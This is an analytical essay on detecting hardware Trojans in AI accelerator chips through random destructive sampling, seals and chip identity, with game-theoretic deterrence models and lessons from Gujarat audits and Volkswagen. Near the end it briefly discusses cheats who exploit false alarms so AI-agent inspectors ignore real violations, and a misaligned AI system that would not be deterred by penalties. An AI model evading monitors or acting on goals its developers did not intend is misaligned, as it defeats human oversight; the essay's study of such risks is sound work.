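In December 2010, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection of nuclear warhead dismantlement, with British staff playing the nuclear-armed host and Norwegians playing the inspectors. For security reasons, the host insisted on supplying the seals and attaching them itself. The inspectors could choose at random which seals to use and could check them afterwards. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), the partners' presentation, says that the random choice "went some way to compensate" for the host's control of the equipment, and calls the procedure awkward. The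 inspectors completed their visit with little confidence in the result, partly because they knew too little about the warhead container to judge whether the seals would work on it.

Chip inspectors should have an easier time here. A crate of accelerators isn't secret, so both sides can study it and try to break into it before they agree on a seal. Each side could also put its own seal on every crate, so that neither side could open it alone.

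### Proving that the chip is the one on the list

If the foundry gets past the seals, it can replace a tampered chip selected for inspection with a clean one. The clean chip must then pass as the selected one, which is easy if the only identification is a number stored in fuses. The foundry programs the fuses, so it could have given both chips the same number at the start. Cankaya points out that a blown fuse can't be restored, so a smuggler would find it very hard to change one number to another, but this doesn't prevent the foundry from assigning duplicate numbers.

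A physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips, provides a stronger identity. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains how a chip can derive a secret key from such a circuit each time it powers up, and suggests recording the matching public key of each verified chip on a public ledger. If the list contains these public keys, the swap becomes much harder. If B is an unmodified copy of the reference design, it can't produce A's key, because its manufacturing differences aren't the same as A's. To pass as A, B would need extra circuitry holding a copy of A's key, and the laboratory could find that circuitry when it compares B with the reference design.

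This protection is imperfect because, according to *Research Directions*, researchers have sometimes read such circuits without disturbing them. The argument also fails if the approved design lets the factory write a key into the chip, because B can then hold A's key and still look untampered.

A chip can prove its identity only while it works. Once the laboratory starts removing layers, the chip can no longer sign anything, and the remaining silicon is anonymous. The workshop notes discuss whether a laboratory could stop halfway and use the remains as evidence of tampering, but they give no way to link the remains to the chip's identity. They mention watermarking the hardware as an idea that needs more work.

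Fuses might help here after all. *ZTEE*, Flashbots' longer essay on trustworthy chip supply chains, treats blown fuses as a security risk because they are relatively large features that a physical attacker could read. Their size would also let an inspector find the serial number in images of the dismantled chip. Both sides could read the number and check the key while the chip still runs, then find the same number under the microscope. A forger would need to manufacture a false chip with the right number in it, which very few organisations could do at 3 nanometres. A dishonest laboratory could therefore no longer pass off just any altered chip as the one it received, though a matching number wouldn't prove that the chip is the same one.

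### Checking the inspectors

A laboratory can cheat too. It might take a bribe to overlook a Trojan, report that a chip is clean without inspecting it, or falsely report a Trojan to frame a foreign competitor.

*ZTEE* proposes assigning chips to laboratories at random, so that a manufacturer can't steer a bad chip to a friendly one. A second laboratory would check every alarm, and some of the chips that passed would be examined again. But the proposal assumes an inspection method that leaves the chip intact. An attempt to do without this assumption stalled because a laboratory can produce pictures of a Trojan but can't show which chip they came from.

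With destructive inspection, then, the choice is mostly between examining more chips and having two laboratories examine each one. Suppose a third of the laboratories secretly work for the foundry and hide any tampering they find. In the example with 1,000 tampered chips in a million, examining 1,000 different chips once each would have a 49% chance of producing an honest report of tampering. If two randomly chosen laboratories examined each chip, the same number of examinations would cover only 500 chips, and the chance would fall to 36%. Inspectors therefore do better to send each chip to one laboratory and use a second only for disputes.

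The workshop notes suggest catching lazy inspectors by slipping altered chips into the batch. The organisers would publish a commitment to the list of altered chips in advance and reveal the list after the results. If a laboratory skips one chip in ten, 29 planted chips give a 95% chance that it will miss at least one, provided it can't tell which chips were planted and would recognise the changes if it looked.

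According to the notes, planting altered chips has several problems. The manufacturer would have to make them, which gives it practice at tampering and an excuse for having altered chips. It's also unclear what should happen when a laboratory misses a planted chip, which might be an honest mistake, or reports a chip that isn't on the planted list, which might be a real discovery. The alternative mentioned earlier, planting discrepancies in the laboratory's copy of the reference design, avoids the first problem. It also makes a false report easier to judge, since the supervisor knows which cells should fail to match.

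### Second opinions and secret designs

The workshop's best answer to disputed findings is to examine chips in public, as some officials do when they recount votes. For accelerators, the audience would have to be representatives of the foundry, the designer and the inspecting states, who would watch in the room from the opening of the seal to the last image. Each side would take a copy of the image files, and publishing the files' hashes the same day would make any later retouching detectable.

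Inspectors could also keep two reserve chips for every chip in the sample, taken from the same wafer and stored under joint seal. If the laboratory reports a Trojan, a laboratory of the foundry's choice opens one reserve chip and a neutral laboratory opens the other. A foundry that used a second mask on that wafer would normally have changed all three chips. If the first laboratory faked its images, both reserves would be clean. For a sample of 1,000 accelerators, the 2,000 reserves would be worth $80 million, but holding them for three months would cost only about $2 million, and the maker could then sell the unused ones. Reserves don't help if only one chip on the wafer differs. That dispute would have to be settled using the remains of the first chip and its chain of custody.

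This monitoring threatens the confidentiality of the reference design. The designer owns the layout, which also reveals details of the foundry's process that foundries protect with confidentiality agreements. *ZTEE* considers several ways to let outsiders rely on a comparison they can't see. The simplest is a committee whose members get access to the files and confirm that the layout follows from the published logic and that the images match the layout. One honest member is enough to expose a false statement, but a committee picked by the foundry would convince few rivals. After a few such confirmations, the approved images could serve as the reference for other chips. Flashbots also mentions cryptographic proofs, which would reveal only the result but require a great deal of computation. It warns that a foundry that hides its layouts will probably object to the images as well.

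Another option is a sealed computer that compares the images with the layout and displays only "match" or "no match". Nuclear researchers call such a device an information barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. The host has to believe that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to believe that it contains no hidden switch, but neither trusts modern electronics enough to believe this. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors, reasoning that nobody at the time could have sabotaged it for this purpose.

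That trick won't work for chip inspection because the old processor is too slow. One layer of a Blackwell accelerator produces about 64 terabytes of images, and reading one byte per tick at one million ticks a second would take two years. The comparison needs fast modern computers, whose chips may well come from the foundry under inspection. A committee of people, backed by rules on equipment, is probably more realistic. Arms control offers a precedent for such rules. Under the START nuclear treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission allowed the inspected side to partly disassemble the inspectors' radiation detectors, provided the inspectors were present and the detectors weren't damaged.

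### How arms inspectors choose between identical instruments

Arms-control specialists have also applied random selection to measuring instruments, which is closer to chip sampling than anything else in nuclear inspection. A device that has been near a warhead may hold secrets, so the host won't let inspectors take it home and dismantle it. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, describe a method in which the host instead presents several identical copies of the device. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart in their own laboratory. If the copies really are identical, a clean result for the second also applies to the first.

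If a host rigs five of the ten copies, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors take a rigged copy to the laboratory and catch the host. The host succeeds only if a rigged copy goes into use and a clean one goes to the laboratory, which happens 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). No other number of rigged copies gives the host a better chance.

MacArthur and colleagues warn against treating random selection as a panacea. It lets inspectors do the difficult examination where they have time and equipment, but they must then make sure that neither copy changes after the draw, including the one that stays in the host's building. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain that this is awkward because both sides want to be the last to handle the device. They propose that both sides design it jointly, that the host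 approve several copies, and that the inspectors then choose among them at random, with the leftover copies kept under joint seal as spares. They call the selection "the tip of the iceberg" and say that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

### The chip the buyer actually uses

Huang raises a more basic objection to sampling. Inspection destroys the sampled chip, so the buyer gets a different one, and the inspected chips are, he writes, "merely representative" of the one in the buyer's possession. Sending the buyer's own chip away for a non-destructive examination isn't much better, because strangers handle it on the way back. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

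The objection is right about any particular chip, but a clean random sample is still evidence that tampering is rare. If the laboratory can recognise the change and finds none in 2,995 randomly chosen chips, a buyer who receives one random chip from the same production can be fairly confident that the risk of it being tampered with is below one in a thousand. That is little comfort to a buyer who has 10,000 chips and could lose a valuable model through a single bad one.

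Even this limited conclusion fails if the foundry chooses who gets which chip, which is why the schemes in both Flashbots documents assign chips to buyers at random. It also fails if somebody swaps the chips later. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the reported case of a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China, so that what the inspectors had correctly observed was soon out of date.

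Repeating the inspection on chips in use would narrow the gap, and *ZTEE* suggests doing so every few months on a random sample. Huang's method would let buyers inspect chips themselves. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip's structure from behind while the chip is on its circuit board, if the package leaves the back exposed. Each pixel in one of his images is about 1.7 micrometres across, which is fine enough to count memory blocks and notice a substituted chip, but not to find a small Trojan. Flashbots estimates that a trigger activated by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors. At the transistor density of a Blackwell accelerator, 400 transistors would fit into about three square micrometres, roughly the area of one pixel.

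Flashbots concedes that the threat of detection might deter most Trojans, because discovery would badly damage a manufacturer's reputation, but rejects this as too weak for its users, who want assurance about the specific chip that holds their secrets. A government trying to keep a foundry from tampering with thousands of chips can rely on deterrence, provided the foundry believes that the draw is fair, the seals will hold, and a finding of tampering will withstand its denials.

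## When the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from tampering

A foundry deciding whether to tamper has to weigh its gain if nobody notices (G) against its loss if inspectors catch it (L). The detection probability (D) depends, as before, on the sampling rate and the number of tampered chips. If staying honest counts as zero, and a foundry that gets caught also forfeits its gain, the average result of tampering is:

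(1 − D)G − DL

Tampering doesn't pay if this is below zero, which means that:

D > G/(G + L)

If the loss from being caught equals the gain from undetected tampering, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of detection to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, a chance above 10% is enough. Avenhaus (2004) reaches the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, but writes it as a limit on the chance of escaping detection.

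An authority that has already chosen its sampling rate can calculate how large the loss from being caught must be to deter tampering. The loss must exceed (1 − D)/D times the gain, where D is the probability of detection. At a sampling rate of one chip in a thousand, the loss must exceed about 0.6 times the gain to deter tampering with 1,000 chips, 9.5 times for 100 chips and 999 times for a single chip.

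The gain usually also depends on the number of chips. Suppose each tampered chip is worth $1 million to the foundry. Tampering with 1,000 chips then gains $1 billion, and a loss of $582 million deters it. Tampering with 100 chips gains only $100 million, but deterring it requires a loss of $950 million. For one chip, the required loss is $999 million. Because the required loss rises as the number of tampered chips falls, a loss of $1 billion, the value of one chip divided by the sampling rate, is enough to deter tampering with any number of chips.

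Random inspection can deter tampering if one tampered chip is worth little. But if the chip lets someone steal an AI model worth $5 billion, the penalty would have to be about $5 trillion, which is more than any foundry owns.

### Why inspectors are tempted to stop

So far we have assumed that the inspectors carry out their programme whatever the foundry does. In practice, an authority that believes the foundry is honest may question paying to destroy good chips. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

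Suppose tampering would gain the foundry $1 billion, getting caught would cost it $4 billion, and undetected tampering would do $10 billion of damage. A year of inspections costs $200 million and has a 63% chance of catching the tampering in time to prevent the damage. The average results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Foundry stays honest | Foundry tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Authority −0.2, foundry 0 | Authority −3.9, foundry −2.2 |
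| Authority does not inspect | Authority 0, foundry 0 | Authority −10, foundry +1 |

If the authority always inspects, the foundry does not tamper. The authority could then save $200 million by not inspecting, but without inspections the foundry does better by tampering, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that a basic game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone), and that it includes some inspection and some cheating. Here the authority inspects in a random 32% of years, and the foundry tampers in 3% of years. Inspections and damage together cost the authority an average of $316 million a year.

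The authority does much better if it can commit to an inspection policy in advance. If it commits to inspecting in a random third of years, the foundry loses $54 million on average by tampering, so it stays honest, and the authority pays only $67 million a year. Sampling every year at a lower rate also deters tampering. With 1,000 tampered chips, sampling one chip in 4,000 gives a 22% chance of detection, just above the 20% threshold given by G/(G + L).

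In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call it leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The announcement has to be credible, because the inspector is still tempted to save money by inspecting fewer chips. An authority could make this commitment credible by writing the inspection rate into the agreement, paying the laboratories in advance and letting the other parties count the destroyed chips.

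The announced rate can differ between chips. Avenhaus points out that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable. If being caught would cost $4 billion, deterring tampering that would gain $4 billion takes a 50% chance of detection instead of 20%, and about three times as many samples.

An inspection programme that succeeds can look like a waste of money. Avenhaus describes how Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half of what they cost. If the inspectors had checked every passenger, everybody would have bought a ticket and there would have been no fines. A chip programme that deters tampering will likewise destroy chips every year without finding any tampering.

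A fixed number of inspections causes a different problem if the foundry can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an opponent who sees each inspection happen. With two periods, one inspection that never misses, and a penalty four times the gain G, the inspector should, by von Stengel's formula, inspect in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The foundry still gains G/6 on average, because it can wait and tamper safely if the inspection has already been used.

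Deciding separately in each period whether to inspect closes this gap. With a 21% chance of inspection in each period, the risk of being caught always outweighs the gain from tampering, and the authority carries out only 0.42 inspections on average. But it must be able to carry out two, which it will need to do about 4% of the time.

A commitment to inspect also has to let the inspector respond to unexpected results. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares committing to enforcement in advance with adjusting it to the violations that actually occur, when enforcement can repair some of the harm. A chip authority could do both by guaranteeing a minimum sampling rate and keeping the right to take more samples after a suspicious result.

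### Games about hardware Trojans

Engineers have also used game theory to model hardware Trojans. Most of these models are about which kind of Trojan a buyer should test for, and some don't allow for an honest foundry.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a manufacturer that inserts one of several types of Trojan and a buyer that can test for only some of them. The manufacturer pays a fine if the buyer tests for the inserted type; otherwise, the buyer suffers damage. Because the manufacturer must insert a Trojan, a higher fine may change which type it picks, but the game can't show whether any fine would deter tampering altogether.

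Saad and colleagues' treatment of misjudged risk is more useful here. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, and let each side overestimate or underestimate what the other will do. Deterrence depends on the risk the foundry thinks it faces. If the real chance of detection is 63% but the foundry thinks it is 20%, the loss from being caught has to be four times the gain from tampering to deter it, instead of 0.6 times.

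In *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, Brahma, Njilla and Nan allow the manufacturer to choose not to insert a Trojan, but they conclude from their first model that it would never make that choice. That conclusion is wrong when the fine is large. In their numerical example, the manufacturer loses 20 units on average by inserting a Trojan. It would do better to insert nothing if a clean chip were worth less than about 35 units to the buyer.

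Their other model gives the buyer a testing budget, and here honesty can win. Tampering stops if the buyer tests for each type of Trojan with a probability above:

(B + V)/(F + V)

B is the buyer's benefit from a clean chip, F is the fine, and V is both the damage that an undetected Trojan of that type does to the buyer and the manufacturer's gain. If B is zero, the expression becomes V/(F + V), which is the simple condition G/(G + L) with V for G and F for L.

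B appears in the formula because Brahma and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A manufacturer that delivers a good chip therefore loses whatever the buyer gains from it. This makes deterrence look much harder than it is. In one of their examples, B is 80, the fine is 150 and the two types of Trojan do damage of 20 and 40. The buyer has to test for them with probabilities of 59% and 63%. If B were zero, 12% and 21% would be enough, and the buyer could cut the testing budget from 36.6 to 9.8. If B were larger than the fine, no amount of testing would deter the manufacturer.

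Real foundries get paid for good chips and want the customer to come back. The zero-sum assumption is more plausible for a hostile state that would be glad to see its rival without working accelerators. Even then, the state's gain from a Trojan need not equal the buyer's loss.

In the budget model, the manufacturer always tampers when the buyer cannot afford enough testing. In an example with four types of Trojan and a buyer's budget of 50, Brahma and colleagues raise the fine from 200 to 400. The manufacturer keeps tampering and shifts towards the more damaging types. At a fine of 400, the buyer would have needed a budget of about 53 to deter tampering.

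### A treaty between two rivals

For a state, the main penalty for getting caught may be its rival's response. Aarne and Petrie model this in an appendix on whether an AI agreement between two major powers would last. Each power can keep to the rules or secretly break them to get ahead in AI. Once either discovers a violation by the other, both abandon the agreement and race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. P(doom) is the chance of such a catastrophe in a race, and P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. (The D in this expression stands for defection, not detection.) Cheating doesn't pay if:

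U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. They think verification could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below that limit. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, only slightly above even odds.

They also say that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), the agreement is stable however likely the cheater is to win. But the threshold that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/U(W), which is the same only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, the agreement is stable by their rule, but anyone with more than a 36% chance of winning would gain by cheating.

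The model has no separate detection probability, but one can easily be added. Suppose that a state caught tampering early has a 50% chance of winning the race, while one that goes undetected has a 90% chance. With Aarne and Petrie's values, the state's expected payoff is 0.675 if it is caught early and 1.215 if it isn't, compared with 1 for honesty. The gain from undetected tampering, G, is therefore 0.215, and the loss from being caught, L, is 0.325, so the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to deter tampering. Sampling one chip in a thousand achieves this if the state needs to tamper with more than about 500 chips, and it would probably need to tamper with far more than that to win an AI race by training models in secret.

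Tampering with governance circuitry could be more tempting than other violations. Aarne and Petrie note that if chips enforce the rules directly, a state that gets around them gains a larger lead, because its rivals' chips remain restricted. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, both sides own unrestricted chips and can respond to a violation at once, although the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous.

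Their model probably overstates the fear of losing. As they acknowledge, most states would rather be defeated by a rival than destroyed in a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit drops to 68%.

### What a foundry, an insider and a state stand to lose

The fine in Saad and colleagues' game represents a cancelled contract, a damaged reputation and money paid to the buyer. For a foundry, the lost contract may be the largest of these. By the earlier figures, five million accelerators a year require 250,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or $5 billion in orders. If half of that is profit and the customer stays away for three years, the foundry loses $7.5 billion. With one chip in a thousand sampled, that loss is enough to deter the foundry from tampering with 1,000 chips for a gain of up to $12.9 billion, 100 chips for up to $790 million, or one chip for up to $7.5 million.

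Deterrence is much weaker for a separate guarantee processor. Selling five million of them at $20 earns only $100 million a year, so the same calculation puts the manufacturer's loss from being caught at $150 million. That would deter tampering with 1,000 chips for a gain of up to about $260 million, but tampering with 100 chips only if the gain were no more than $16 million. Inspection is affordable because the chip is small and cheap, but this also means the manufacturer has little business to lose. An agreement would need a further penalty, such as the loss of the foundry's other contracts, a large fine or prison for its managers.

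If the foundry's own government orders the tampering, it can compensate the company for lost sales, decline to prosecute anyone, and punish managers who refuse. The foundry must then weigh its government's threats against those of foreign customers, which may be weaker.

An insider acting alone may weigh a bribe, or relief from blackmail, against losing a job and perhaps spending years in prison. But finding a Trojan doesn't reveal who inserted it. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing the change and investigators then have a 20% chance of identifying the person responsible, the insider's risk of punishment is only 18%. An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service may have left the country before the laboratory finishes its inspection.

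A state that tampers risks retaliation, such as sanctions or the loss of access to foreign technology, and the collapse of an agreement it may value. Its chip industry would also lose customers uninvolved in the dispute. But ending the agreement also hurts the state that imposes the punishment, so a cheater may reasonably doubt that its rival would abandon a useful treaty over a thousand chips. Smaller penalties, agreed in advance and increasing with the number of chips tampered with, would be more credible.

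### How the expected loss shrinks

All these losses are smaller if the punishment is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others accept a finding as deliberate tampering by the foundry, and then a 50% chance that anyone acts on it. Only one discovery in four leads to punishment, so the penalty has to be four times as large. If the foundry also keeps its whole gain after discovery, the penalty must be larger still:

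| Tampered chips | Loss needed if punishment is certain | If one discovery in four is punished | If the foundry also keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 × gain | 2.3 × gain | 6.3 × gain |
| 100 | 9.5 × gain | 38 × gain | 42 × gain |
| 10 | 99 × gain | 398 × gain | 402 × gain |
| 1 | 999 × gain | 3,996 × gain | 4,000 × gain |

A foundry can say that a changed circuit was a mistake. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on monitoring data centres in rival states, argues that deterrence weakens if cheats can pass anomalies off as malfunctions, but that the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The paper recommends measuring the usual causes of false alarms before the system goes into use. It also recommends that both sides agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends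 in a finding of either error or malice.

An authority could avoid much of the argument about intent by requiring the foundry to declare every mask revision in advance. Any undeclared change that affects the governance circuitry would then count as a violation, even without proof of motive. This rule would sometimes punish an honest foundry for an accidental defect, so the penalty for a first finding would have to be moderate.

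Inspectors may be convinced that a chip was tampered with but unable to convince anyone else. Cryptographers have met the same problem in software. *Calling out cheaters* describes protocols that give an honest party who detects cheating a certificate to show a judge, and that prevent a cheater from forging one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that people would then fear public humiliation or legal action so much that even a small chance of detection would deter them. Dismantling a chip produces no such certificate, and the nearest equivalent is the set of reserve chips under joint seal.

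If one foundry makes all the leading accelerators, its customers can't easily leave. In the example above, withdrawing orders for a year would lose the foundry $5 billion in sales and the designer, with no chips to sell, $200 billion. A foundry that knows this won't take a threat to withdraw orders seriously.

A second supplier would make the threat more believable, though developing one could take years. Another option is a bond, a sum that the foundry deposits with a neutral party and forfeits if a tribunal confirms tampering. To deter a gain of $100 million from 100 tampered chips, the bond would have to be about $950 million. At the 10% financing cost assumed earlier, that would cost the foundry $95 million a year.

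**Late detection.** If tampering brings a steady gain, the total grows until inspectors detect it. Avenhaus studies a violation whose gain grows over a year, with a thorough inspection at the end that always finds it. To deter the violation, the penalty has to exceed the whole year's gain. One additional inspection that never errs halves the penalty needed, because it limits how long the violation can go undetected. If the additional inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation, the penalty needed is two-thirds of the year's gain.

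Letting a tamperer keep the gain after being caught matters most where deterrence would otherwise be easy. If detection always leads to punishment, it raises the loss needed to deter tampering from 0.6 to 1.6 times the gain when 1,000 chips are tampered with, but only from 999 to 1,000 times the gain when one is.

### Whom sampling can deter

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, named the kind of opponent that all these calculations assume. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Cryptographers had usually designed protocols either for people who follow the instructions but snoop, or for people who will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, institutions and individuals for whom the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

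Their definition guarantees that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a given probability, which they call the deterrence factor. The attempt may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation, the other side opens one at random to check it, and both sides use the remaining copy. This gives a deterrence factor of 50%, which rises to 90% with ten copies.

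Aumann and Lindell's protocol applies random destructive inspection to software, where copies cost almost nothing to make. Cryptographers can therefore open nine copies to check them and use the tenth, while chip inspectors who open one chip and release 999 must rely much more on the penalty to deter tampering. Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol never accuse an honest party. A laboratory that inspects photographs of chips can't guarantee this, because dust could be mistaken for tampering.

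The 2026 working paper applies the covert-adversary idea to treaties between hostile states. It argues that random sampling makes the inspector's job far easier, because a cheat has to evade every inspection and a single detection is enough to expose it. One commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted this. The paper proposes using AI agents to look for forbidden work, and the commenter expected them to raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the inspectors to ignore a real one. Another added that a cheat would not need to avoid the samples, because it could keep its violations within the normal range of errors and rely on the false alarms to get inspectors used to dismissing anomalies.

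A foundry could introduce harmless deviations for years, each with an innocent explanation, until inspectors stopped asking about them. This is less of a concern for chips than for AI agents judging computer traffic, because inspectors can re-examine a suspicious cell and work out what the altered circuit does. But it is still a good reason to investigate every undeclared change to the governance circuitry, even when it looks harmless.

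A third commenter pointed out that deterrence works only on someone who cares about what happens after getting caught, a limit that better evidence won't remove. A misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might not care. If such a system controlled part of a chip's design or production, the threat of lost contracts might not deter it. The same is true of some people and governments. For example, a state that expects to be at war within a month has little reason to worry about sanctions next year.

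Sampling works best against a foundry that wants to stay in business and would need to tamper with many chips. It can also deter a state that values the agreement and expects to need its trading partners. It is much less effective against an insider who can disappear, or anyone who needs to tamper with only a few chips.

### When nobody is left to punish the violation

A successful violation might also remove the threat of punishment. Petrie and colleagues write that enforcing rules on the chip itself could be particularly valuable if AI becomes so powerful that a violation "would undermine the ability for any actor to punish it". For example, a state that gained a decisive military advantage from a forbidden AI system would have no reason to fear an inspector's report published afterwards.

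In such a case, only detection before the violation succeeds counts towards D. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. If a laboratory needs three months to examine an accelerator and the tampered chips could achieve their purpose in two, inspection may not deter anyone, even if the sample is certain to contain a tampered chip.

The gain may also be enormous. If it is 100 times the loss from being caught, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 99%. With 1,000 tampered chips, inspectors could reach that by sampling about one chip in 217, which is expensive but not unreasonable. However, they would need to be almost certain that their method can detect the change. If there is a 2% chance that it can't, the chance of detection can't exceed 98%, however many chips they sample.

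On-chip enforcement can block a violation instead of punishing it, but only if the foundry hasn't built a way around it into the chip. Sampling was supposed to deter the foundry from doing that. The argument is circular if the only protection for the on-chip rules is a threat that stops working once someone breaks them.

Holding guarantee processors until the laboratory clears them is affordable and avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't address the tampered chips that the sample or the laboratory misses. Fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would help with those, because no foundry could break the rules alone, even if nobody caught it tampering.

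## What existing inspection regimes show about deterrence

In theory, a foundry stops tampering once its expected loss exceeds its expected gain, but managers and governments don't always act on such calculations. Nobody has yet run a sampling programme that would show how a foundry reacts. The closest evidence comes from inspections of factories, cars, exported chips and nuclear plants, though some of these cases resemble a foundry much more than others.

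### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of these factories chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

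Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the state regulator. For two years, about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory.
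- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which let the factory pass and looked less suspicious than a very low reading. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

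The factories responded too, cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

A 20% repeat rate was a serious threat to auditors who cheated habitually. An auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them.

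The trial is better evidence about inspection laboratories than about foundries, because the random checks were on the auditors. It supports assigning chips to laboratories at random and paying the laboratories from a common fund. Measurements are harder to repeat on chips than on factory chimneys, which can be tested again ten days later. Delayering destroys the chip, so a second laboratory would have to open one of the reserve chips.

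The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory can still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if auditors need a reputation for leniency to win their next contract. The stakes were also small, since the plants had less than about $2 million of capital and their owners were deciding whether to run a filter or treat their waste water. A state that wants a hidden switch in a rival's data centres has far more to gain, and nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether inspections would deter it.

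### Twice as many inspections, much the same pollution

The same researchers ran another trial in Gujarat at the same time, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The regulator doubled its own inspections at a random set of these plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

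In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that factories in the programme were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters there or to impose a costly penalty, so for most factories the extra inspections led only to more letters. In terms of the deterrence condition, the probability of detection rose but the loss from being caught stayed close to zero, and no increase in inspections can make up for that.

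Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which factories to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit those it expects to pollute most ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the trial data, the researchers estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

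That looks like an argument against random sampling in general, but I doubt it carries over to chips very far.

A regulator has clues about which factories are likely to pollute heavily, such as what they make and how they did at their last inspection. An inspector facing a million chips with the same part number has almost no clues about which ones were tampered with, and a foundry that knew which clues inspectors followed would avoid producing them. If inspectors do find a clue, such as an undeclared mask revision or a tip from an employee, the Gujarat result is a good reason to follow it in addition to sampling at random.

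### Volkswagen's three test cars

Volkswagen had much more to lose than a textile plant. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that regulators first identified. If the software was worth $1,000 per car to the company, cheating made financial sense only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3%.

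Volkswagen had reason to think its chance of being caught was that low, because it had designed the software around the official test, which therefore had a sensitivity of zero. Every one of these cars contained the software, so regulators would have needed to sample only one if their test had been able to detect it.

The exposure of Volkswagen's emissions cheating began in 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

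The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion, and an American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison.

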